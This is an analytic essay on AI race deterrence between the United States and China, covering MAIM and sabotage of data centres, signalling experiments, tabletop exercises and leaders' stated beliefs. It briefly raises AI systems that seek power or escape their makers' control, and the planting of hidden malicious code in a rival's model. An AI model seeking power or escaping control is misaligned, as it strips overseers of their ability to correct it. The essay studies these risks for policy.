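Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states could already cripple advanced AI development. This development depends on hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. When they wrote in September 2025, security at most laboratories was lax, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against these threats, but the time and money required would put it at a disadvantage in the race.

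Critics of this strategy think a developer would recover from sabotage. MIRI points out that engineers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts it. Malicious software that destroys hardware would have to spread across many kinds of machine before anyone switched off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Delaney mentions that China might instead hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the United States afraid to use the model for military purposes.

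Missiles would do more damage, but there may be too many targets. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are referring only to the much smaller number of sites that can train the most advanced models. The relevant number depends on how easily a developer could move its work elsewhere after an attack, which could change if training spreads across many smaller sites.

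*The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a third in Bahrain in March 2026. Balents calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of dozens more sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. The strikes support the claim that large data centres are exposed. They are weaker evidence that sabotage could halt an AI project, because a country with many data centres could lose three and still have far more to fall back on. Iran was also retaliating against small neighbouring states in a war that had already begun, whereas China would have to attack the territory of a nuclear power in peacetime.

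In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that even severe sabotage of data centres could hold back AI permanently. Researchers would keep improving algorithms and chips, and eventually a developer could pass the old frontier without a giant data centre. Deterrence would have slowed AI, perhaps enough to be useful, but it would then have to end or change.

However, delay may be enough for a close competitor. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that a state is endangered by the gap between its AI and its rival's, not by how advanced the rival's AI is. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If that gap remained, sabotage that delayed the United States by six months without affecting Chinese projects would close it. The commenter adds that stealing the American model would also narrow the gap, so theft could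 replace a missile strike. Neither method would help for long if the United States had already automated its research, because a gap of a few weeks might then become decisive. If each side sabotaged the other equally, both would slow down and the gap would stay the same.

A state with no competitive programme of its own cannot use delay in this way. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia, for example, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing its models.

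### Whether a government would dare

A state that can sabotage its rival may still be afraid to. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. The United States could add to their fear by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres.

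Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially this American threat to show that vague deterrence works. If it has kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep them from attacking American AI. Their example therefore supports their claim that a red line can be vague, but weakens their claim that states will be willing to sabotage their rivals.

Existing norms also discourage sabotage. Governments regard training a model as legitimate business, and most would regard a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Stokes, quoted in the press, says that conventional munitions could destroy data centres but that bombing them would cross a major threshold in US-China relations. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and argue that sabotage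 is a form of self-defence because the real act of aggression is trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. They may be right about where opinion will end up, but a state deciding whether to attack would need to know what its rival thought at that moment. A rival that still saw its project as ordinary commerce would see the attack as unprovoked.

Small early attacks could help make the threat believable, as both MIRI and Delaney point out. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American officials might dismiss another one as a bluff. A series of increasingly serious attacks would be harder to dismiss. But it would also give the United States time to strengthen its defences, and might anger the public enough to make backing down politically impossible.

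### When stopping costs as much as being stopped

A threat of sabotage also deters a state only if the threatened loss outweighs what the state could gain by continuing. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a state that halts its own programme loses essentially the same thing it would lose to sabotage, the programme itself. So it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

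The condition for deterrence given earlier shows why this is such a serious problem. A threat works if the challenger's belief that the deterrer will act, *p*, is above (*V* − *S*) / (*qV* + *K*). If a state ends up with nothing whether it stops or is sabotaged, the value of holding back (*S*) and the added cost of an attack (*K*) are both zero, and the condition becomes

*p* > 1 / *q*.

The chance that the sabotage succeeds, *q*, is at most 1, so *p* would have to be more than 1, which is impossible. Even if the state is certain that it will be attacked, it loses nothing by trying.

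In reality, trying is expensive. If a project costs 20 and success is worth 100, a state should give up once it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 80 per cent. Stopping voluntarily also has advantages that the RAND argument leaves out. The state keeps data centres that it might otherwise lose to bombing, and can use them for other things. If the threat of sabotage also holds back its rivals, the state no longer has to fear that one of them will dominate it. In the notation above, *K* and *S* would then both be positive. The size of *S* depends on whether the state believes that its rivals have stopped, so even a strategy built on threats needs the assurance that Schelling thought essential.

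MIRI concludes that the threat of sabotage alone would probably not deter a state from pursuing a prize as large as world dominance, and that other states would have to add punishments, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would make escalation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to be deterred. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research, it might switch to less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Most of these are reasons to obstruct a rival, which may be worth doing but isn't deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja also do not believe any state would actually carry on in the face of such a response, but that is the point in dispute.

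Protecting a project is also doubtful evidence of aggressive intentions. A state that wanted only to be safe from sabotage would disperse and fortify its data centres too, and Mazarr recommends that the United States do this to make war less likely. If China followed Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, it would take these measures as a sign of belligerence, which is how Jervis's spiral begins.

The threat of sabotage could even speed up the race. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. A developer that expected sabotage in a year would therefore have a reason to finish before then, or to hide its progress.

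### What leaders would have to believe

Deterrence works only if leaders take the consequences into account, and MIRI identifies a complication that did not arise with nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, so a government can race by doing nothing, and it may leave its companies alone for fear that interfering would make it lose the race. A foreign threat aimed at the government might then reach people who do not think they have made a decision.

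Leaders also have to recognise the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja think they will, because many American security analysts already understand the argument and Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. Delaney is less sure, because more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that the current kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may not react until it is too late. Even by spying very effectively on American laboratories, Chinese leaders would not learn how an unprecedented technology will affect the balance of power.

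Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that a government may carry on in good faith until someone attacks if it does not believe in MAIM. A state will hold back only if it expects sabotage, which it will do only if it thinks its rivals regard its project as a serious threat. So MAIM can work only if the important governments already believe in it.

This would happen only if superintelligence looked different to its builder and its rivals, and Mazarr's account suggests that it might look unthreatening to both, leaving neither side a reason to attack. He expects AI to advance in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. A government that announced a policy of sabotage might therefore create a fear that did not exist before, if Mazarr is right about current beliefs. But if he is wrong about the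 technology, the fear could come suddenly, and states would be unprepared for it.

### Two effects that could go either way

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing and think deterrence deserves further study, but two uncertainties keep them from endorsing deterrence in most circumstances. One is whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely. Important AI projects will probably become much more secure, and large numbers of AI systems may find and fix flaws in their software. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, missiles will be the only option left. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. But a race also carries a risk of nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine which risk is larger.

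Much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and Khoja and their critics also comes from comparing MAIM with different alternatives. Rehman and colleagues at RAND compare it with a gradual competition in which few people are thinking of war. They warned that under MAIM each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with a race in which everyone is already thinking of war. They say that states would be just as frightened without MAIM, and would have no agreed steps or regular talks to restrain them.

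The other uncertainty is whether deterrence would make AI systems more or less likely to pursue goals their makers did not intend. Deterrence would slow development, giving researchers more time to learn how to prevent this. But states in a hostile stand-off would also want AI that could watch, resist and prevail over their rivals, and training systems for that purpose might make the systems more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much a stand-off would add to this risk.

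### Protection instead of threats

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that such promises would achieve little on their own, because the two countries trust each other too little. The United States would therefore also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI so that it had less to fear, and protect its infrastructure well enough that nobody could expect to get away with an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

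These plans conflict with MAIM over practical decisions that governments and companies may soon face. MAIM works best if AI projects stay vulnerable. Delaney says that someone who favoured it might recommend building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and interfere without missiles. Someone who preferred an American lead would fortify the data centres, spread training across many sites and promise severe retaliation. A country that tried to do both could end up with defences strong enough to alarm its rivals but too weak to stop them. Delaney thinks research on verification would be useful in either case.

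Defending a data centre against sabotage does nothing to reassure a rival who fears what its owner will build there. Mazarr relies on gradual progress and a promise of restraint to keep that fear small, but Patell and Guest found that such promises are very hard to make believable.

### Facts about AI and guesses about minds

Some of these disputes are about facts that engineers or intelligence agencies could investigate, such as how many sites can train an advanced model, how long a developer would need to replace a destroyed data centre, and how well an outsider could tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial work. How quickly automated research would lead to superintelligence is also a factual question, though people may not learn the answer until it happens.

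Other disputes are about what governments would think and do. Even if we knew exactly how long a cyberattack would delay an American project, we still would not know whether China would dare to launch it, or whether the US president would see it as a warning or as the start of a war. Evidence about the technology helps answer these questions only to the extent that it affects what leaders believe.

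Delaney's own estimates are mostly of this second kind. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to each estimate would raise the result to 39 per cent, and subtracting ten would lower it to 15. The calculation may also leave out MAIM's greatest possible success, in which the United States holds back because it expects an attack. China would then never need to launch one, so Delaney's second step would not occur as he defines it. He recognises that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack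 if it expects the United States to fight back.

The estimate concerns whether MAIM will happen, not whether it should. Wildeford and Delaney complain that *Superintelligence Strategy* blurs the two questions. A reader could think a sabotage stand-off likely and still want to prevent it. Delaney says whether MAIM should happen depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slower pace would help safety research, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one that the United States dominates.

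Nearly everything written about MAIM is expert argument of this sort. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), another example, collects papers that Perry World House and RAND commissioned from specialists in AI, international relations and national security. Such work is good for finding steps that a proposal has left out, as the RAND researchers did when they asked what a state would gain by stopping. It cannot show how often the missing step would cause failure, because no government has yet faced the choice.

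There is also less independent agreement among the critics than their number implies. Mazarr co-wrote the RAND commentary and then his own alternative, and Abecassis drew on Mazarr's earlier review for the seven conditions. Mueller co-wrote both the commentary and the Rideout strategy. Wildeford and Delaney based some of their points on the commentary, and Delaney's later essay collected arguments from all of them. Hendrycks is defending his own proposal in a publication that he edits and the organisation he directs funds, though the publication also ran Arnold's criticism.

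## Experiments and simulated crises: how threats and promises are read

Signalling models assume that when a state sends a costly signal or stakes its reputation on a promise, its rival works out which types of state would have done the same and revises its beliefs accordingly. It is hard to tell from history whether governments do this. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, give two reasons: states often combine cheap talk with costly signals, and researchers rarely know what each side believed beforehand. Experimenters can avoid both problems by randomly assigning people messages that differ in only one respect.

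### Paying to be believed

Quek tested his four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. They all read that Country X was threatening to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed piece of territory. Quek varied what the threat cost X. For example, some people read that X had paid a cost it could never recover, and others that X would pay only if it failed to carry out its threat. The cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale on which 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These are the average ratings:

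| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

These results partly support the models, because the most expensive signals had the highest ratings in every row. Cheap signals were rated no higher than free ones unless the cost was reducible, meaning X would get its money back by carrying out the threat. Quek thinks this fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Participants knew the scale went up to 10, so they could see that X had chosen to spend very little.

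Quek also suggests that people discount installment costs because they fall in the future, but the evidence for this is weak. Raising the installment cost from 0 to 10 added 0.35 points to the average rating, which could easily be due to chance, while the same change in the tied-hands experiment added 0.46 points, which was statistically significant. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that the two effects differ in size.

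The first column of the table is a bigger problem for the models. When the cost is 0, all four signals are the same zero-cost threat, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the 0.85 points that the highest sunk cost added. Quek assigned people to the four experiments at random, so the wording probably accounts for most of the gap. Reducible costs may also look more effective than they are, because their ratings rise from an unusually low start. A low-cost reducible signal, at 4.04, was still less believable than a zero-cost threat in the tied-hands wording. If a government designs a signal around its cost, its rival may therefore react to the wording instead.

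Some historical evidence supports reducible costs as a signal, though. A state can make a threat of war more believable by taking on some of the burdens of fighting in advance, even if this doesn't improve its chances of winning. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced that he was evacuating the families of American personnel from the US base at Guantanamo Bay. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek, drawing on Soviet sources, notes that this report was among the key intelligence Khrushchev received just before he proposed a settlement. Similarly, a state that threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project could make the threat more believable by first protecting its own power grid against retaliation, but this might also convince the rival that an attack was coming whatever the rival did.

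People who rate a threat in a survey lose nothing if they are wrong, but in an earlier experiment, published in 2016, Quek had players earn money in a signalling game. Players he randomly assigned to be more resolved were more likely to pay for a signal, roughly as the theory predicts. The price was high enough that, in theory, only resolved players would pay it, so receivers should have backed down when they saw a payment and stood firm when they didn't. Instead, they were equally likely to back down whether or not they saw a payment. This is worse for deterrence than if the senders had departed from the theory, because a deterrer can send a signal that perfectly distinguishes it from a bluffer and still gain nothing.

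### Threats that cost nothing

In Quek's 2016 game, 51 per cent of online players and 56 per cent of laboratory players also backed down when they received a free threat. Tingley and Walter studied such threats in a game where a defender met eight challengers in turn, each of whom chose whether to challenge or stay out. One defender in three was strong and earned more by fighting than by giving way. The others were weak, and earned 160 by giving way to a challenger but only 70 by fighting. Challengers could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers, but not whether it was strong or weak. The players were students paid according to their results.

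After five repetitions, Tingley and Walter made one change, requiring the defender to tell each challenger whether it would fight. Nobody else saw the message, so a defender could break its word without harming its reputation.

In theory, the messages should have made no difference, because both weak and strong defenders have reason to threaten, and defenders threatened in 91 per cent of cases. But the share of first challengers who went ahead fell from 83 per cent without messages to 38 per cent after a threat. In the second round, if nobody had yet challenged the defender, the share fell from 100 to 52 per cent. Threats stopped working in later rounds, when challengers were slightly more likely to go ahead if they had received one. By then, challengers were relying on what they could see the defender had done.

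The theory suggests that empty threats corrected a mistake rather than fooling people. A weak defender has good reason to fight its first challengers, because giving way would invite all the rest. Sensible challengers should therefore stay out at the start even if nobody says anything. By this reasoning, the 83 per cent who went ahead without messages were making a mistake, and the threats brought the group closer to the theory's prediction. Tingley and Walter offer a related explanation. Some players understood the game better than others, and a threat may have shown the challenger that the defender understood why fighting early is worthwhile. They also consider the possibility that some people dislike lying or want to be consistent, which would make a threat real evidence of what its maker will do.

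The effect is large, but the evidence for it is limited. It consists of more than a thousand decisions, with only 16 students playing the challengers. The rounds with messages also always came after the rounds without them, so the students had more experience by then. Tingley and Walter think learning cannot explain the change, because behaviour had hardly shifted over the five repetitions without messages. Their own review of earlier experiments, however, reports that talk had little or only temporary influence in games where the players' interests conflicted. In one bargaining experiment, players gained from lying at first, but the other side punished them for it later.

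Talk helped more in experiments where the players' interests partly coincided. It helped people coordinate when both wanted to match the other's choice, and it made cooperation more likely in a prisoner's dilemma. So whether two governments would gain from talking about AI depends partly on whether they think their interests overlap. If each would pause as long as the other did, the experiments with shared interests are the better guide. If one is determined to win, Tingley and Walter's game is closer, and talk may help only in the first confrontation. Their companion study, *Reputation Building in International Relations* (2011), found that players in these repeated games generally build reputations, so a government that failed to enforce its first red line could not expect much from announcing a second.

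Making a threat also changed how the defenders themselves behaved. In the first round, the weak defenders were about 16 percentage points more likely to fight after threatening than when they could not send messages, although a difference of this size among 16 defenders could just about be chance. Defenders who had backed down once fought in 17 per cent of later cases if they could send threats and in less than 3 per cent if they couldn't. In a more recent experiment, *Credible Threats* (2025), communicated threats similarly led players to punish each other more often, even at a cost to themselves, and deterred others from exploiting them.

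When a threat carries no penalty for bluffing, game theorists usually assume that making it doesn't change the sender's incentives. If people feel bound by what they have said, such threats are more believable than their models predict, but also more dangerous. A leader might threaten to strike a rival's data centre without meaning it, and then find it hard to back down.

### Why strength can weaken a threat

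Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, start from the puzzle that the United States often fails to get its way by threatening, even though it has the power to punish almost anyone and a record of doing so. Of 15 prominent attempts at coercion that they cite, none succeeded completely, and more failed than partly succeeded.

Their explanation is that power makes a threat more believable and an assurance less so. A state strong enough to punish defiance is also strong enough to make another demand after the other side complies. In the 1990s, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that his country could go from 20 to 70 per cent compliance and still have no guarantee against another attack, because the motives were political. More threats would not have addressed that concern. Libya is a more successful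 case. Muammar al-Gadhafi dismantled his nuclear programme after 2003, having repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government, which must have made the same assurance harder for the next government to believe.

Cebul and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants imagined a dispute in which China made demands of the United States. The researchers varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past after others complied. Participants were more willing to comply when they believed both China's threat and its assurance of restraint if the United States complied. A stronger China made the threat more credible and the assurance less credible, while a history of restraint made the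 assurance more credible.

This supports the earlier suggestion that a military build-up can either strengthen or weaken deterrence. In the basic case of the earlier calculation, the prize was worth 100 points, and the challenger was deterred only if it thought the deterrer more than 77 per cent likely to act. Suppose a build-up raises the challenger's estimate from 70 to 90 per cent, but also makes it expect to lose 20 points by complying. The threshold then rises to 92 per cent, so the challenger goes ahead.

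Survey experiments are well suited to finding this kind of effect, because in real disputes the same facts affect both whether a target believes the threat and whether it believes the assurance. The political scientist Todd Sechser found that states resist more often when the state making the demand is nearby, has attacked them before or can project its power. He thought that they feared further demands, but acknowledged that his data could not prove it. Cebul and colleagues asked people directly how far they believed the threat and the assurance. Sechser argues that weak states fight to look tough and so discourage later demands, while Cebul and colleagues think the target may expect those demands to come anyway and see no reason to give anything up. If Cebul and colleagues are right, a government might refuse to halt its AI project even if refusing did nothing for its reputation.

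Patell and Guest cite this experiment when they argue that a reputation for restraint would make an American pledge more credible. It is reasonable evidence for the direction of the effect. But in the survey, China had shown restraint while other states could still resist it, so the result may not carry over to a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

Threats can also fail because people resent them. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang call it "provocation" when threats or force make a target more determined to resist. Provocation is hard to identify in history, because a state that fights harder after a threat may have been determined all along, or may have learned something new from the threat. They used survey experiments designed to exclude these explanations and found strong evidence that provocation happens. Their evidence about its causes was only suggestive,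 but pointed to honour, vengeance and concern for reputation.

Most of the models leave out provocation, because in them a threat can change what the challenger expects to happen but not how much it minds giving way. If threats commonly provoke leaders too, that would be a particular problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on small early acts of sabotage to persuade a rival to stop. Each act might make the rival more certain that worse will follow, but also less willing to be seen to yield.

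### Reassuring a suspicious rival

A promise of restraint matters most when its audience is a government that expects the worst, but such a government may also be the hardest to persuade. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds after a costly signal, and the signals drove opinions further apart.

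Kertzer and colleagues see this as motivated scepticism, meaning that people accept evidence that suits their existing outlook and dismiss evidence that doesn't. They conclude that a signal's cost does not by itself determine how people read it. This is a serious problem for the models only if suspicious people treat the signal itself as weaker evidence, as motivated scepticism implies, because opinions can also drift apart without any bias. Suppose a restrained state is three times as likely as an aggressive one to send a certain signal. By the rules of probability, an observer who saw a 50 per cent chance that the sender was aggressive should now see a 25 per cent chance, while one who started at 90 per cent should come down only to 75. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 50, although both have reasoned correctly.

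That difference could determine whether a state is attacked. The rival in the restraint example would attack if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of being dominated. If it starts at 40 per cent and takes the signal at full value, with a likelihood ratio of 3, its estimate falls to 18 per cent and it waits. If it decides that an aggressive state would have been almost as likely to send the same signal, with a ratio of, say, 1.2, its estimate falls only to 36 per cent and it attacks, even though the leader has given up just as much.

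Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found another asymmetry in a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of conciliatory ones. A state that mixed the two would therefore look steadily more hostile. For example, if a hostile act tripled the odds that a state was aggressive and a friendly act divided them by only 1.5, an observer who began with a 20 per cent belief that it was aggressive would be at 33 per cent after seeing one of each.

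Kim calls this a negativity bias, but a cautious government might do the same for good reasons. An aggressive state has a motive to fake friendliness, but a peaceful one usually gains little by faking hostility. In Patell and Guest's model, both types make the same promise for this reason. The finding therefore doesn't show that people behave differently from what the models predict. It does suggest that American voters would be slow to trust Chinese concessions on AI, and that a US president who relied on such concessions might have trouble defending them.

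Leaders also rarely judge a rival on their own. In a large experiment on group decisions, Kertzer and co-authors found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when new information arrived. In a small group, first impressions may matter more than any later signal. The higher starting estimates help a deterrer, since a cabinet that already thinks its opponent is determined needs less convincing that a threat is real. But if the cabinet started by dismissing a threat, even a signal that requires real sacrifice may not change its mind.

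All this evidence comes from ordinary people, mostly American, and heads of government may respond differently. Quek mentions one study of costly threats in which a "super-elite" sample responded much as a national sample did. Tingley and Walter strongly suspect that leaders vary in strategic skill about as much as the students in their experiments did. Neither point addresses the circumstances in which leaders decide, with intelligence reports, rivals at home and possibly millions of lives at stake. The experiments are better evidence that a response is common among people than that any particular leader will share it. For deterring China, the lack of Chinese participants in most of this work may matter more than the lack of leaders. Cebul and colleagues studied how Americans read a threat from China, but policymakers often need to know how Chinese officials would read one from Washington.

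### Sabotage on the tabletop

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies in an imagined crisis and react to each other's moves. Researchers have much less control than in a laboratory experiment, but players can invent responses that an experimenter would not have offered them. David Abecassis of MIRI reports on two exercises about advanced AI, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The players representing the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. Both sides continued their projects more slowly, and the situation was stable. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He describes his sample as limited.

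This does not show that sabotage would fail, because in an exercise the rules or the organisers determine how much damage an attack does. If the organisers believe that developers can quickly restore a training run from a saved copy, sabotage in the game will cause only delays, whereas if they think that a few sites are irreplaceable, it will cause projects to collapse.

The players' choices are more informative. Players often sabotaged nuclear-armed rivals, which critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction doubt a state would dare to do. They also kept pursuing their AI projects despite the prospect of sabotage, which supporters expect to make states hold back. The exercises are therefore weak evidence against both sides, and they resemble the outcome MIRI expected, in which sabotage obstructs a project without deterring anyone.

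This evidence has limits. Players don't suffer the consequences of a war they start in a game, so they are probably more willing than a government would be to attack and to carry on under attack. Much of the sabotage was also covert, so some players may have received neither a threat nor an assurance.

A more revealing exercise would announce the threat in some games and leave it unspoken in others. It would also ask players privately, at each step, how likely they thought an attack was and what they expected to happen if they stopped. Some players might carry on because they think the other side is bluffing, and others because they believe the threat but expect to be dominated if they give up. Researchers could not tell these two groups apart from their moves alone, but they could from their answers.

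## Documents, statements and surveys: what the rivals appear to believe

Analysts cannot ask Xi Jinping or Donald Trump why they made a decision, as researchers can with players in an exercise. They instead infer the two leaders' beliefs by reading official plans, speeches and summit statements and comparing them with what each government does. The beliefs that matter for deterrence are how much each side values the prize, what it expects to happen if it holds back, and what it thinks its rival would do to stop it. In the race models, each side's view of how dangerous the technology is also matters.

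### What there is to win

American leaders describe AI as a contest with a winner. The Trump administration titled its 2025 policy plan *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

It is much less clear what American leaders think the winner would get. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many policymakers under President Biden came to think that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give the first country to have it lasting dominance. Trump may believe this too, or he may only mean that the leading country will have the best weapons and sell the most software. A threat that would stop a country seeking those advantages might not stop one seeking lasting dominance,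 so a Chinese official wondering whether threats could work would need to know which Trump meant.

American policy on chips fits better with a belief in the smaller prize. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the whole contest would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help build one. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules, aiming to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. These reversals may reflect arguments among officials more than a settled view of how large the prize is.

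China's best-known official AI goal, set out in a 2017 plan by its cabinet, the State Council, is to become a world leader in AI by 2030. It could achieve that by spreading ordinary AI through its economy, without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. Drawing on several China specialists, Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that the Chinese diplomat Chen Xu stressed "safe deployment and responsible application" when he described AI discussions among Asia-Pacific governments in November 2026. But he was speaking as chair of a multi-country meeting, so his words are only weak evidence of what China's leaders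 want.

Chinese companies' purchases may be better evidence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right about the orders, China seems to have put independence from American suppliers ahead of speed. That would be an odd choice for a government that expected the AI race to have an outright winner within a few years. However, some Chinese companies may have been renting better chips abroad, and Bessent had reason to play down sales that his government had permitted.

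### How dangerous each side thinks AI is

Xi and Trump both spoke about the dangers of AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that Trump opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" it.

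Taken at face value, these remarks suggest Xi is more worried than Trump. In the earlier trust dilemma, a state that feared a catastrophe needed much less confidence in its rival before it would pause. If so, the United States would be harder to persuade to pause than China.

But almost any government could endorse "human control". Xi might have been thinking of a superintelligence that escapes its makers, of weapons that fire without orders, or of chatbots that spread ideas the Communist Party dislikes. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, is more specific. It argues that if a model escapes or gets out of control, the Chinese and US governments both need to know immediately what has happened. The idea of losing control of AI has therefore appeared in Chinese state media, although this does not show that Xi expects it to happen.

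### What each side expects if it falls behind

How much a government values holding back depends on what it thinks its rival would do with a lead. Some prominent Americans expect China to use one badly. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", and Alex Karp, head of the military software company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Someone who believes this will see little value in an agreement to slow down unless it restricts China equally.

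There is less direct evidence of what Chinese leaders expect from an American lead, but many published statements could alarm them. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, described a strategy for a group of allied countries to advance quickly while denying their rivals the best chips. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries would then either become liberal democracies in return for a share of AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. To a Chinese leader, this could look like a plan to overthrow the Communist Party.

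Amodei runs a private company, but Chinese readers may not see much difference. Chinese military researchers consistently took Google DeepMind's successes as a sign of American state power, according to research by Jenny Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. That reading would have some basis today, since the US government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts to supply AI for military use. However, Xiao's finding doesn't show what the researchers expected the United States to do with that power. Military analysts, whose job is to look for threats, may also be more suspicious than the leaders they advise.

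Trump personally assured Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office, so even if Xi believes him, he can't infer from the promise how the next president will act. Patell and Guest called this the type-shift problem. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in the same article, thinks Chinese officials already distinguish between Trump and his government, blaming the latest chip restrictions on divisions within the administration while wanting to stay close to the president. If so, they may not take each hostile measure as proof that the United States as a whole is hostile.

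The penalties that the two governments discuss openly, and so may expect from each other, concern trade. In the week of the summit, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, and China could also resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States. Neither side publicly threatened at the summit to sabotage the other's AI projects. According to Jacob Stokes, American agencies still need to work out what evidence would justify such an attack.

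### Who built the story of a race

Many of the people who warn Americans about an AI race have something to gain from it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and two co-authors traced how technology companies promoted the idea, and one of the co-authors summarised their research in the Transformer article. They date American fears of losing such a race to China's 2017 plan. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the company's user data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

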